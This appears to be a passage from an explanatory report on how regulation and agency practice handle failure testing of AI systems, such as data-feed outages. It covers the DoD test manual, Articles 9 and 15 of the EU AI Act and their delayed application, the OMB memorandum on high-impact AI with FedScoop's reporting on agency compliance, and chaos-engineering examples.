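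The manual also requires testers to support ways of disengaging a system or returning it to an earlier version or a safer mode, but it doesn't authorize them to keep a system out of service themselves. They write reports under its parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), and the milestone decision authority, a separate acquisition official, decides whether the program proceeds. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still listed the manual on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in March 2026.

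Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing a feed outage. It requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup and fail-safe plans among other methods. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Neither article specifies an outage test, and a provider could argue that almost any result is as resilient as possible.

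Once the rules apply, a provider with reason to believe that its system doesn't comply will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and national authorities will be able to order the provider to do so. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. This year's changes to the act kept that duty, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

None of this is binding yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The main reasons it gives are delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for assessing compliance. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, must now comply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For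 AI in products such as medical devices, the obligations will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The missing standards matter particularly for outage tests because they could define "as resilient as possible" in terms a tester can measure.

The OMB memorandum applies to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. They must also monitor the systems for unforeseen circumstances and changes in the data, train the operators, and provide a fail-safe where practicable. An agency that can't see a supplier's model or code may test by sending queries and observing the answers, and could comply without ever testing the system with an input withheld.

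If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it. The memorandum requires agencies to take certain steps but sets no minimum test result. An agency could find that its model misses most fraud during an outage, add a modest safeguard, obtain a signature and keep using the model. But it would have to stop using even an excellent model that it had never tested.

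The AI Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk rules on credit scoring, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the payment company's model. But a US agency that used a similar model to detect fraudulent claims for government services would have to presume that it was high-impact.

Agencies also have some freedom in applying the "high impact" label. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services applied it to only two of its nearly 450 uses, while the Department of Veterans Affairs applied it to 59% of its uses. Differences in the two departments' work probably don't explain the whole gap.

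### Do failure tests change deployments?

The memorandum's deadline of April 3, 2026 tested whether such duties affect which AI systems agencies run. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Several, including the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, did not respond. Veterans Affairs completed the required records for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. NASA kept its one high-impact use, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

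The four uses at Veterans Affairs come closest here to a documented case, but FedScoop does not report that any of them failed a test. An agency might also retire a system because a contract ended or nobody used it. The same uncertainty applies to the roughly 9% of about 3,600 uses that agencies had retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

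Failure tests lead engineers to change software. Netflix shortened a waiting time after an experiment, and Uber's tests led to repairs. *The Verification of a Distributed System*, a set of slides, quotes an account from the payment company Stripe, whose engineers shut down the main server in a database cluster to see whether another would take over, and lost all the data in the cluster. But Stripe's database was not an AI system, and the quotation doesn't cover what the company did next.

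There is therefore little public evidence of how test results lead to deployment decisions. It is hard to find a published case in which an organization simulated the loss of a data feed and then restricted, suspended or withdrew an AI system because of the result. Such cases may go unreported, since a company that cancels a launch after a bad drill has little reason to announce it, whereas a company whose service fails in public has to explain itself, as Cloudflare did.

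An organization can collect this evidence about its own tests with almost no extra work. Before each assessment, the person who will accept the risk writes down what they would decide without it, and afterward compares that with their actual decision. If ten assessments in a row change no decisions, the system may be very reliable, or the team may be choosing scenarios it expects the system to pass.
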